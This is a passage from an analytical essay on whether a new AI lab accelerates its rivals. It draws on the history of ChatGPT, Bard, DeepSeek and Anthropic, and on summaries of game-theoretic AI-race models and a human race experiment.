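Roose did not say which rivals they had in mind. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) and a 2026 Reuters investigation both report that rumours of a chatbot from Anthropic led Altman to order a release within about two weeks. Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, but probably only a few of them knew why Altman made this decision. The two reports may also share some sources. As early as March 2023, a participant in an online discussion guessed that ChatGPT owed a lot to someone at OpenAI seeing or hearing about a demonstration of Claude, but put the probability at only about 30%.

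OpenAI employees who spoke under their own names gave a different account. In The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, who worked on the chatbot, said that OpenAI co-founder John Schulman had the deciding vote. Some of their colleagues had wanted to wait for GPT-4 or a more polished product. Schulman and Altman pushed for an early release because both thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly.

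Brockman made the release sound closer to desperation. He told Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, that the first testers had not known what to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but that also went badly, partly because it lacked the right data. Releasing the general chatbot was almost a "Hail Mary", or last-ditch attempt. A Forbes article from February 2023, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), adds that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot the previous autumn, but changed its mind after the alternatives failed to catch on among its own staff and image generators such as Stable Diffusion set off a rush of interest in AI.

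These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they explain different parts of the decision. The failure of the expert chatbots explains why OpenAI had a general chatbot to release and nothing better, and Schulman's argument explains how the doubters lost. Neither explains why OpenAI gave its staff two weeks to release the chatbot when a much better model was a few months away, but fear of a rival does. Roose reported that fear within about ten weeks of the launch, before ChatGPT's origins had become a legend and people had credit to claim.

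Fundraising may also have affected when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kahn noted that the company was in the middle of raising a large round at the time, although it called the timing a coincidence. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told CNBC that the executives spent an entire meeting debating whether to release ChatGPT at all. In the interview, which OODA Loop excerpted, he recalled Altman as a big proponent of "just trying it". Altman seems to have been acting more on a hunch than in response to an emergency, though a rumour about a competitor could have strengthened the hunch.

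The best evidence about Altman's thinking is an email he sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, which became public through Musk's lawsuit. Altman wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers before "Stability or someone else does". Stability AI was the young company behind Stable Diffusion. In the passage reproduced by Willison, Altman wrote that such a release would discourage others from releasing similar models and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

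The email concerns a different product and does not mention Anthropic. But Altman wrote it at the time, to people he answered to, so it is stronger evidence than a later recollection. Two months before ChatGPT's release, he was timing releases with new companies in mind and hoping to cut off their funding. Competition therefore probably influenced when ChatGPT was released. The chance that Anthropic in particular was the deciding factor is closer to even, because Stability and Meta were also releasing models that autumn.

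### What the early launch changed

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it said it had finished training the underlying GPT-3.5 model in early 2022. It had also finished training GPT-4 by August of that year, according to its later technical documents. Whatever hurried the launch therefore did not speed up the training of either model.

The public got a chatbot an estimated 15 weeks sooner than if OpenAI had kept to its plan and launched its first big chatbot with GPT-4, which it released on 14 March 2023. The gain might be a little smaller, because OpenAI might have released GPT-4 earlier if ChatGPT's success hadn't kept much of the company busy. Engineers took computing power from other projects to keep the site running, so the launch could even have slowed OpenAI's research for a while.

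The larger effect was on investors. Venture firms tried to buy shares from OpenAI's employees, and in January 2023 Microsoft announced an investment of up to $10 billion. The launch can't have caused all of this, because OpenAI was already raising money. Still, if an investment boom starts 15 weeks early but is otherwise the same, it could bring better models forward by up to 15 weeks, though probably by less, because chip factories and data centres take longer than that to build.

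Altman's hope of keeping new companies from getting funding did not come true, at least in the short run. By February 2023, Anthropic was in talks to raise $300 million, and investors who had never heard of GPT-3 wanted a stake in an AI company. OpenAI did not release the small open model he had proposed.

### Google's code red

Google had the technology for a chatbot well before ChatGPT, and demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021. That year, two of its engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left to found a chatbot company, Character.AI, after Google declined to release an earlier chatbot they had built. Google and other large companies held back partly because they feared a chatbot would misbehave in public and cause them legal trouble.

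After ChatGPT launched, Google reportedly declared a "code red" and sped up work on many of its AI products. It announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public on 21 March, 16 weeks after ChatGPT's release. According to an article republished by the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York, ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment". The institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, called the competition "a race to the bottom" and worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood them.

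Bard first ran on a version of LaMDA, so Google's immediate response to ChatGPT was to release existing technology earlier. In April 2023, Google then merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and the combined group released its first Gemini model that December. Two teams that had competed for chips and staff now trained one large model together, which very likely produced better models sooner. Google might have merged them eventually without ChatGPT, but it had owned both for nine years without doing so.

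Google's code red is the strongest documented case of a rival speeding up its research as well as its releases. But it is hard to use as evidence about founding money, because OpenAI was already seven years old, and Musk and the other first donors could not have predicted Google's reaction when they funded it. If OpenAI would have stopped competing without Microsoft's first billion dollars, then Google's reaction was as much a result of that investment as of the founding donations.

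### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab founded in 2023, provoked a faster reaction. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that anyone could download and that rivalled OpenAI's best public model at mathematics and programming. A week later, DeepSeek's app was the most popular free app in Apple's American store. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day because investors thought AI might need fewer chips than they had assumed.

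Altman wrote on X on 27 January that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Executives are unlikely to state R much more plainly. But most of what OpenAI released next was already on its way. Its o3-mini model came out on 31 January, on the schedule Altman had given on 17 January, before DeepSeek released R1, when he said the model was finished and would launch in a couple of weeks.

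OpenAI changed how it released its models. On 23 January, Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would also get o3-mini. In February, OpenAI began to show users more of its model's reasoning; R1 showed its own in full. Altman also conceded that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and in August the company released its first downloadable language models since GPT-2. DeepSeek's effect on OpenAI is easier to see in what people could use, and at what price, than in how good the best models were.

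DeepSeek's published methods may have mattered more for capability. Its report on R1 explained how to train a model to reason by rewarding it for correct answers, and university groups and companies soon reproduced parts of the work. OpenAI and Google already had reasoning models, so they had less to learn from the report than the labs behind them. Publishing probably did more to help other labs catch up than to advance the frontier.

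The fall in spending that Nvidia's shareholders had feared did not happen, but it is hard to find any rise that DeepSeek caused. OpenAI and its partners announced plans for $500 billion of data centres on 21 January, one day after DeepSeek released R1, too soon for the plan to have been a response. Microsoft had set out a budget of $80 billion earlier that month and kept to it.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, ran a hedge fund whose profits paid for the lab, so no worried investor could have prevented any of this by refusing to fund it.

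### Anthropic's coding products and OpenAI

By late 2025, Anthropic was strongest in coding agents, programs that use an AI model to write, run and correct software with little supervision. It had released its agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI sold a competing agent, Codex. In February 2026, the two companies released new flagship models in the same week, and OpenAI introduced a platform for agents that people expected to compete with Anthropic's products (Fortune, 2026).

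When two labs launch models in the same week, one may have moved a launch it had already prepared, but it cannot have trained a flagship model in response. OpenAI made a more substantial change in March, when it moved computing power from Sora, its video generator, to Codex, according to ThePrint. It also wound down the Sora app and shelved its separate web browser.

In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman explained the new focus without reference to Anthropic, saying that OpenAI now believed text models would lead all the way to AGI. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to drop expensive products. Brockman's explanation is compatible with Anthropic having influenced the change. Anthropic had concentrated on text and code while OpenAI was also making videos, and Anthropic's sales were evidence that the narrower focus worked.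 A newcomer can change a rival's strategy by showing it what to copy, though the rival's president has little reason to say so in an interview.

This shift may have affected capability, because it moved chips from a video app to the kind of model that can help with AI research. The amount is not public, but ThePrint reported that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. If 2% of that moved from Sora to Codex, the $1 billion a year would buy less than four days of progress at the rate in the earlier invented example.

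Rivalry also affected fundraising. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (June 2026) described the labs as trying to outdo each other in their private rounds and then in the rush to go public, with the winner getting chips, data centres and talent first. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. Anthropic filed its IPO papers confidentially on 1 June, and OpenAI filed later that month. Some of these investors might have put the same money into AI without the contest, and some of the chips one lab bought were then unavailable to the other. So the rounds show that the labs were competing hard, but they reveal little about how much faster AI developed because two labs were bidding instead of one.

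Labs other than the newer one could also alarm OpenAI. When Altman declared his own "code red" in December 2025, the main threat was Google, which had just released Gemini 3. When several strong labs are competing, it is hard to tell which one caused a particular rival to hurry.

### Labs that led to other labs

The slowest way to respond to a new lab is to found another one. Several of the best-known newcomers began when someone left an older lab or lost trust in it.

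| New lab | Year | Link to an older lab | Reason the founders gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Musk and Altman feared Google's control of DeepMind | A counterweight to Google |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Its founders left OpenAI | More attention to safety |
| xAI | 2023 | Musk had left OpenAI's board | A "truth-seeking" alternative |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Sutskever left OpenAI | Safety work free of commercial pressure |
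| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | Its founder was OpenAI's technology chief | AI that people can understand and adapt |

The founders' reasons were probably not the only ones. The Greek newspaper To Vima reported that disputes about power and credit also helped drive Amodei and his colleagues out of OpenAI. In a 2024 statement quoted by Fortune (2024), OpenAI's leaders complained that Musk had told them they would fail, "started a competitor", and then sued them.

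An older lab makes a new one easier to found, even without a quarrel. It trains researchers in skills that few other employers teach, and its success persuades investors to back the people who leave. This explains the founding of Thinking Machines Lab better than distrust does.

DeepMind's first backers are responsible for only part of what followed. Suppose there was a 50% chance that OpenAI would not have existed without DeepMind, and the same chance that Anthropic would not have existed without OpenAI. Then there was about a 25% chance that Anthropic depended on DeepMind through this chain, and each further link lowers the figure. Musk, for instance, had the money and the desire to start an AI company by 2023 whatever had happened in 2010. But even a 25% share of responsibility for a frontier lab's existence is large compared with anything Thiel's $2.3 million could have bought as scaling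 capital.

### Anthropic's delayed chatbot

Anthropic said in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, which was months before ChatGPT's public release. It said it used the model for safety research instead of releasing it because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, on the same day as GPT-4, by which time the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

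The delay was expensive, which makes Anthropic's explanation for it more believable. A 2023 report on how companies and governments can signal their intentions, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, treated the delay as a costly signal, meaning an action that is credible because whoever takes it gives something up. The report said the delay showed Anthropic's willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that followed ChatGPT. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board, so she was praising a competitor. Anthropic may also have had practical reasons to wait, since it was a small company in 2022 and a popular chatbot needs a great many chips.

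If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, the rush for chatbots might have started around five months earlier, so the delay probably did some good. But that comparison is between two choices open to a lab that already existed. Someone deciding whether to fund Anthropic in 2021 had to compare a world with the lab to a world without it, where there would have been no Claude to hold back and no rumours about it.

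If Hao and Reuters are right, OpenAI hurried because people there had heard rumours of Claude, even though Anthropic was keeping it off the market. Staff at the two labs had been colleagues until recently, and many had friends in common, so the chatbot was unlikely to stay secret. A lab that wants to avoid provoking its rivals therefore has to keep them from hearing about its unreleased products, as well as limit what it sells.

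The restraint also reached a limit in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that the model outperformed its competitors on most of the common tests. Some people who had followed the company felt misled because they had understood its leaders to say that Anthropic would stay close behind the frontier without pushing it forward.

### Does splitting a team slow both labs?

A new lab might also slow its rivals by taking their staff. When the leaders of the GPT-3 project left for Anthropic, OpenAI lost people who knew more than almost anyone about training large models, including some who had worked out how reliably models improve with size. Anthropic gained their expertise but had to buy its own chips, write its own software and repeat work its founders had already done.

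The dates are consistent with a slowdown. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020, 15 months later. GPT-4 came out 34 months after that. But GPT-4 was a far larger project, OpenAI held it back for months of testing, and Microsoft had to build a new supercomputer for it. The gap might have been just as long if nobody had left OpenAI.

The loss also shrinks with time, because a lab with money can train or hire replacements and people move in both directions. Schulman, who had made the final decision on ChatGPT, joined Anthropic in 2024. So did Jan Leike, who had helped refine ChatGPT and complained on leaving OpenAI that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Each time, OpenAI lost an experienced researcher and a close competitor gained someone who knew how OpenAI worked. Over several years, the spread of knowledge could easily outweigh the disruption.

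### How large was the response?

The known episodes probably exaggerate the typical response, because journalists write about the rivals that panicked. No one has reported that a rival declared a code red over Adept or Inflection, two well-funded labs that started in 2022. In 2024, Amazon hired Adept's leaders and Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff. A funder who generalized only from the reactions to ChatGPT and DeepSeek would greatly overestimate how strongly rivals usually respond.

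Guesses about ChatGPT's effect put a rough upper limit on how much Anthropic accelerated AGI through that episode in its early years. Christiano's and Habryka's guesses of how far ChatGPT's release would bring AGI forward ranged from one to 16 weeks. Anthropic could at most have caused the release to happen when it did. If there was an even chance that the rumour about Claude decided the timing, Anthropic's expected contribution was at most half of those figures, or between about four days and eight weeks.

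That is much less than the six months assumed for L and R together in the invented example. For the total to reach six months, most of the effect would have to come from Anthropic's own research or from the years after 2023, when its products competed directly with OpenAI's.

The departure of the GPT-3 team had the opposite effect. If it set OpenAI back by more than eight weeks, it outweighed even the highest of these estimates, and R was negative for Anthropic's first two years. Losing about eleven people, including the leaders of its most important project, could plausibly have delayed OpenAI by two months, but there is no good measurement of the loss. The sign of R is therefore uncertain for that period. R is more likely to have been positive since then, because OpenAI had time to replace the people it lost and Anthropic had become a rival worth copying.

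## What do models of an AI race predict when a competitor is added?

In a mathematical model, researchers can add a competitor and hold everything else fixed. They can't settle the sign of R this way in the real world, because they can't rerun 2021 without Anthropic. A model's result depends on its assumptions, and reasonable assumptions give different answers about whether rivals speed up. Researchers solve most of these models by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor could gain by changing only its own choice.

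### A race for a patent

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models identical firms racing for a prize such as a patent. Each firm spends a sum at the start, and a firm that spends more has a better chance of success in any given month. The first to succeed takes the whole prize. When another firm joins, each of the others spends less because it is less likely to win. The first success still comes sooner on average, because more firms are trying. This assumes that when one firm spends a little more, the others cut back only a little.

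Suppose a firm has to quadruple its spending to double its monthly chance of success, and interest rates are low enough to ignore. Suppose also that two firms would take 24 months on average to produce the first success. If a third joins, each of the original two cuts its spending by about 11%, which lowers its monthly chance of success by about 6%, but the average wait still falls to 17 months. R is therefore negative here, but it cancels only about an eighth of what the newcomer adds.

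Loury thought free entry would bring too many firms into a patent race, because each firm ignores how much it lowers its rivals' chances of winning, and firms duplicate much of each other's work. The extra firms in a patent race waste only money, and society gets the invention sooner. If the invention is dangerous, getting it sooner may also be harmful.

Later models of competition and research don't all agree with Loury's. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) surveyed them and found no prediction that holds under all conditions. More competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate when the inventor can stop others from using the invention, and generally weakens it when the inventor can't. AI labs have found it hard to keep their methods to themselves, so a model of a winner-take-all race fits them imperfectly.

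### Winning by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The winner can cause a disaster, whereas firms in Loury's model can at worst lose money. Each team gets a random capability between zero and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

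When µ is large, skill matters more than corner-cutting. Another number, e, measures enmity, or how much a team minds losing. It ranges from 0, where teams don't care who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose µ is 1 and a team lowers its safety by one percentage point. Its chance of winning rises by one point, however many rivals it has, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team has also added a point to the risk of disaster in every race it would have won anyway, which is one race in n if there are n teams. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost. For any µ smaller than e × n, this happens at:

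s = µ / (e × n)

Adding a team raises n, the number of teams, and so lowers s, the level of safety. Cutting corners improves a team's chance of winning by as much as before, but the team now wins less often, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause the disaster. If µ and e are both 1, going from two teams to three lowers safety from one half to one third, which raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%.

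The table applies the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* to more cases.

| What each team knows | µ | e | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Its own capability | 5 | 0.5 | 3.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 5 | 0.5 | 10% | 14% | 22% |

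Adding teams makes disaster less likely in only one row, where skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Strong teams then don't need to take risks, so only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. When every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader takes more risk if its lead is smaller, and an extra team usually narrows that lead.

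Frontier labs publish test results and compete for the same customers, so they know a lot about one another, though they keep their unreleased models secret. Their situation is closer to the last row than to the exception.

Reducing enmity can offset the effect of an extra team. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a rule to the same model that the winner gives away part of a very large profit. If every team pledged half of its winnings to causes that it valued as highly as its own profits, the effective enmity would halve, because a losing team would still see half of the prize well spent. If µ is 1 and capabilities are public, the pledge reduces the risk with three teams from 75% to 53%, lower than the 67% for two teams without it. An investor who insisted on such terms might do some good even while adding a lab, but the pledge takes effect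 only if every competitor signs it.

Bova and colleagues describe capability as the product of a firm's talent, money and other resources. On that reading, money that raised every team's potential would increase µ and make disaster less likely, but money that created another team would usually make disaster more likely. But the model doesn't include budgets or determine when AI arrives, so it cannot show how funding affects the trade-off between speed and risk.

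### More firms and richer firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. This lets them change the number of firms separately from the resources each firm has, which is close to comparing founding capital with scaling capital.

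If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. If the number of firms stays the same and each gets more resources, AGI also arrives sooner, but catastrophe becomes less likely if the number of firms is below a critical value and more likely if it is above that value.

The critical number is the number of firms at which they stop expecting to benefit from AGI on average. As an invented example, suppose the winner gets $100 billion if there is no catastrophe, a catastrophe costs every firm $50 billion, and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. The prize is then worth $80 billion on average, and each firm has an equal chance of winning it. Each firm also expects to lose $10 billion from a possible catastrophe, whoever builds the AGI. With four firms, each expects to gain $20 billion and lose $10 billion.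 With ten, each expects to gain only $8 billion, so on average they would all be better off if nobody built AGI. The critical number in this example is eight. It would be lower if the risk rose as firms joined, as it does in the model.

Each of the ten firms still has no reason to stop, because it would give up its $8 billion and continue to face the $10 billion loss from the other firms' work. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

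The value of waiting probably explains why the effect of extra resources changes at the same point. Firms that expect to benefit from AGI want it soon, which tempts them to neglect safety. If they all become richer, AGI is closer anyway, so they gain less by hurrying and can spend more on safety. Dziuda described such firms as having "room to pursue both safety and new capability." Firms that expect AGI to hurt them on average would prefer it later, which gives them some reason to hold back. But if all their rivals become richer, one firm's restraint no longer delays AGI by much, so each firm puts more into speed.

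For a worried investor, the difference between founding a lab and funding an existing one is therefore larger in this model when there are few labs. Money that founds a lab makes AGI arrive earlier and makes it more dangerous. Later funding also makes AGI arrive earlier, but it makes AGI less dangerous when there are few labs and more dangerous when there are many. The comparison with real funding is loose, because in the model every firm gets richer at once, whereas an investor funds one firm, whose rivals may react to its advantage. A new lab may also bring in money that would not otherwise have gone into AI, which would raise both the number of firms and the industry's resources.

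It is hard to tell whether the AI industry is above or below the critical number of firms. Some AI leaders warn of catastrophe while racing to build the technology, which the researchers think their model helps to explain. This behavior would fit an industry with too many firms, but a leader who thinks their own lab is much safer than the others would behave the same way even if AGI were worth having on average.

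### A careful newcomer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that adding a competitor can sometimes improve matters if the newcomer is cautious. Their example is a publicly supported project that puts safety ahead of speed. Private firms have less reason to hurry against such a project, because it is unlikely to beat them and losing to it would be less bad than losing to a careless rival.

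The newcomer's caution has to be credible to slow its competitors. UChicago Harris reports that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. But that company could later win more of the market by breaking its promise, and its shareholders would profit. A public project can more easily leave commercial leadership to others.

This result is the closest the formal literature comes to a defence of founding Anthropic. In the model, rivals slow down because they expect the newcomer to stay cautious. Anthropic voluntarily held back its first chatbot, but its restraint didn't last. If rivals expect a newcomer to become an ordinary competitor once it has customers, they have little reason to slow down in the meantime.

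### How much faster would three labs go than two?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantified the pressure that each additional lab creates. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

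A lab that slows down gives safety research more time before dangerous models arrive. Gan measures this benefit with V, the value of a month, which is how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard. The cumulative hazard is the sum, over the whole period, of each month's risk of catastrophe given that none has happened yet. If V is 5%, another month of delay reduces that sum by 0.05. In the main version of Gan's model, V rises with research spending, so a month of delay is worth more when labs are moving fast.

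A lab stops speeding up where:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)Π / (Π + NB)

The symbols on the right, with the values Gan assigns them, are:

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much more a lab values a payoff that comes one month sooner. It is 0.25%.
- Π is the prize for commercial leadership, which one lab wins.
- B is what every lab is worth at the end if there has been no catastrophe, whether or not it wins. The prize is three times as large, so Π = 3B.
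- κ measures how much a head start helps a lab win. At 0.075, a one-month lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a one-year lead multiplies them by about 2.5.

The formula comes from comparing what a lab loses and gains by speeding up just enough to finish a month sooner. This adds V to the cumulative hazard of the lab's own work, but lowers its own chance of survival only through V/N, because Gan assumes that each lab accounts for one Nth of the industry's hazard. The lab gains r from getting its payoff a month earlier and κ(N − 1)Π / (N(Π + NB)) from better odds of winning the prize. It keeps speeding up until V/N equals the sum of these two gains, and multiplying both sides by N gives the formula.

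With two labs, Nr is 0.5%. Π is 3B and Π + NB is 5B, so the other term is 0.075 × 1 × 3/5, or 4.5%. The total, which Gan calls the lab's hurdle, is 5.0% a month, so a lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard by at least that much. The table gives the hurdle for two, three and four labs, with the resulting speed and risk.

| | Two labs | Three labs | Four labs |
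|---|---|---|---|
| Nr | 0.5% | 0.75% | 1.0% |
| Contest for the prize | 4.5% | 7.5% | 9.6% |
| Hurdle, per month | 5.0% | 8.3% | 10.6% |
| Computing power spent on capability research | 11% | 50% | 95% |
| Takeoff period | 27.7 months | 18 months | 14.6 months |
| Probability of catastrophe | 53% | 75% | 81% |

Each extra lab raises the hurdle because it reduces every other lab's share of the industry's hazard and gives each of them another rival to beat. The third lab shortens the takeoff period by almost ten months, and the fourth by about three and a half more. A fifth has no effect on speed, because four labs have already moved all the computing power their customers were using into research.

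R accounts for all ten of those months. The third lab reaches the end of the takeoff period at the same time as the other two, so its own research doesn't move the frontier. AI arrives sooner only because the first two labs take computing power away from their customers to keep up. In Loury's model, a newcomer also brings the invention forward, but it does so through its own chance of success, while its rivals cut back.

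Gan calls the inputs illustrative, and the three-lab column is mostly an input. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose the value of κ that makes three labs spend half their computing power on capability research. Only the figures for two and four labs are predictions, and they depend on the same choices.

Some of those choices matter as much as the number of labs. When Gan halved κ, so that arriving first counted for less, three labs took 29.4 months and had a 49% chance of catastrophe, making them slower and safer than the two labs in the main version. When Gan refitted the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the hurdle for three labs fell from 8.3% to 1.7%. If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs settle on spending half their computing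 power on research.

### Where the new lab's chips and dangers come from

Each lab in Gan's model also brings its own computing power, the same amount as every other lab, and takes none from its rivals. Gan's figure of ten months is therefore probably too high for a newcomer that gets most of its resources from the existing industry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assumed instead that the industry's total resources are fixed, and still found that more firms meant a faster and riskier race. A real new lab brings some new resources and takes some from its rivals, so it falls between the two assumptions.

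The main version also assumes that a new lab adds no danger. At a given speed, the industry's total hazard is the same with four labs as with two, so each lab accounts for a smaller share of it as labs are added. Gan also tried giving each lab a fixed hazard equal to a third of the original total. The danger from a lab's own work then doesn't depend on how many rivals it has, but the lab still expects a smaller share of the prize as rivals are added.

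Under this assumption, Gan's formula gives a hurdle of 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. So a third lab still makes the others hurry, but a fourth makes them slow down a little. The total risk nevertheless rises with each added lab, up to the five Gan tested, because a catastrophe could begin in more places.

A fourth lab could therefore delay advanced AI slightly while making it more dangerous. The founding formula measures effects only in time, so this would register as a small benefit. A funder who cares about catastrophe has to consider the lab's effect on the level of risk as well as on the date.

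Gan also finds that restraint by one lab reduces the risk much less than restraint by all. If one of three labs cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, whereas it would fall to 6% if all three made the same cut. With Gan's inputs, rivals don't respond at all to a very small cut, and they would speed up if the prize were smaller. These results concern an existing lab that slows down, so they don't contradict the finding that a cautious new lab can help, but they are a reason to doubt that rivals would follow a careful newcomer very far.

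### Firms that can react

The models so far assume that each competitor makes one choice and keeps to it. Real labs watch one another and adjust, so they may be able to restrain each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, anywhere from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate. A catastrophe would end both firms' profits, and it can happen only while the more capable firm is ahead of that knowledge.

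When the danger is low, the firms race. At an intermediate level, racing and restraint are both equilibria, so a firm will race if it expects its rival to race and may hold back if it expects restraint. When the danger is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, because each firm has too much to lose. Competition therefore doesn't always lead to a race, even when the firms care only about profit and no government intervenes.

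In the restrained equilibrium, a firm that has fallen behind goes at full speed until it catches up. The leader moves a certain distance beyond what safety knowledge supports and then pauses. This resembles Hassabis's reported plan to build a lead and then stop, except that in the model a rival that catches up may also pause, provided the two firms have not gone too far beyond what safety knowledge supports.

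In this model, only the leader's capability creates danger, so a firm that is far behind can speed up without adding any. A new lab starting from nothing would be in that position at first. The model includes only two firms, so it doesn't show whether a third would upset an understanding between them. But Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for longer, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A newcomer could add to this problem, since its unreleased AI model would be one more hidden project for the existing labs to worry about.

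Competition can also delay the release of finished products. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release a possibly unsafe AI now or test it privately first. If the first to release gains a large advantage, both may release too early, even though waiting would earn them more in total. But if private tests reveal little and the two products are likely to share the same faults, each firm may prefer to let the other release first and learn from the results, so they may release later than would be best for the pair.

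A rival's early release can make a firm more or less eager to release its own product. The firm becomes more eager when private testing is more informative than watching the rival. Choi and colleagues call the resulting rush a fear of missing out. Their model fits the hurried launch of ChatGPT better than it fits a decision to train a larger model, because it takes both firms' technology as given.

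### An experiment with human players

People don't always behave like the firms in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers in a simple race to test how people behave. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave them a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

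Players who chose Unsafe more often had a higher risk of a setback if they won or tied. A player who chose it every time faced the maximum risk, which the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs.

The researchers had registered their main predictions in advance, and the data did not support them. They had expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. They had also expected players' general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict how often players chose Unsafe, but it didn't.

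They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had just done so. In one of the fullest versions of the analysis, an opponent's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.9. Players who began with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, and barely so. The pattern seems to disappear or reverse after a player's own Unsafe choice. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so someone would need to repeat the experiment before relying on them.

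Another difference is that a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe in most of the AI race models ruins everyone. Many people still chose Unsafe, even when the maximum risk was 90%. If their choices could also ruin others, they might be even less careful, because they would bear only part of the harm, or they might feel responsible for the others and take fewer risks.

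Every race had two players, so the experiment didn't test what happens when another competitor joins. If people do copy an opponent's Unsafe moves, a third player could make a race more dangerous by adding another person who might choose Unsafe first. Suppose each opponent has an independent 50% chance of choosing Unsafe in the first round. A player with one opponent then has a 50% chance of seeing an Unsafe move, and a player with two has a 75% chance of seeing at least one. But people might respond less when one of two opponents chooses Unsafe than when their only opponent does. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the same race to more than two companies, with language models instead of people making the choices.

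## Without the new lab, would someone else have done the same work?

A funder whose money was decisive can still apply the replacement argument to the lab and say that someone else would have done the same work. Suppose nobody else would have paid for OpenAI in 2015. Google might still have built the same language models a year or two later, or somebody else might have founded a similar company. The first donors would then have affected who did the work much more than when it was done.

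This reply is harder to answer than the original argument, because it applies even if every other investor would have refused to fund the lab. The best evidence concerns Google, which had nearly everything it needed to do the same work first.

### Why Google didn't build GPT-3

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. By then Google had designed its own AI chips, built some of the world's largest data centres and hired many of the best people in the field. But Brin (2025) told a Stanford audience in *Google Origins and AI Futures* that the company "messed up". He said it hadn't taken the transformer seriously enough or invested in scaling it up, and had been "too scared" to release chatbots because they say dumb things.

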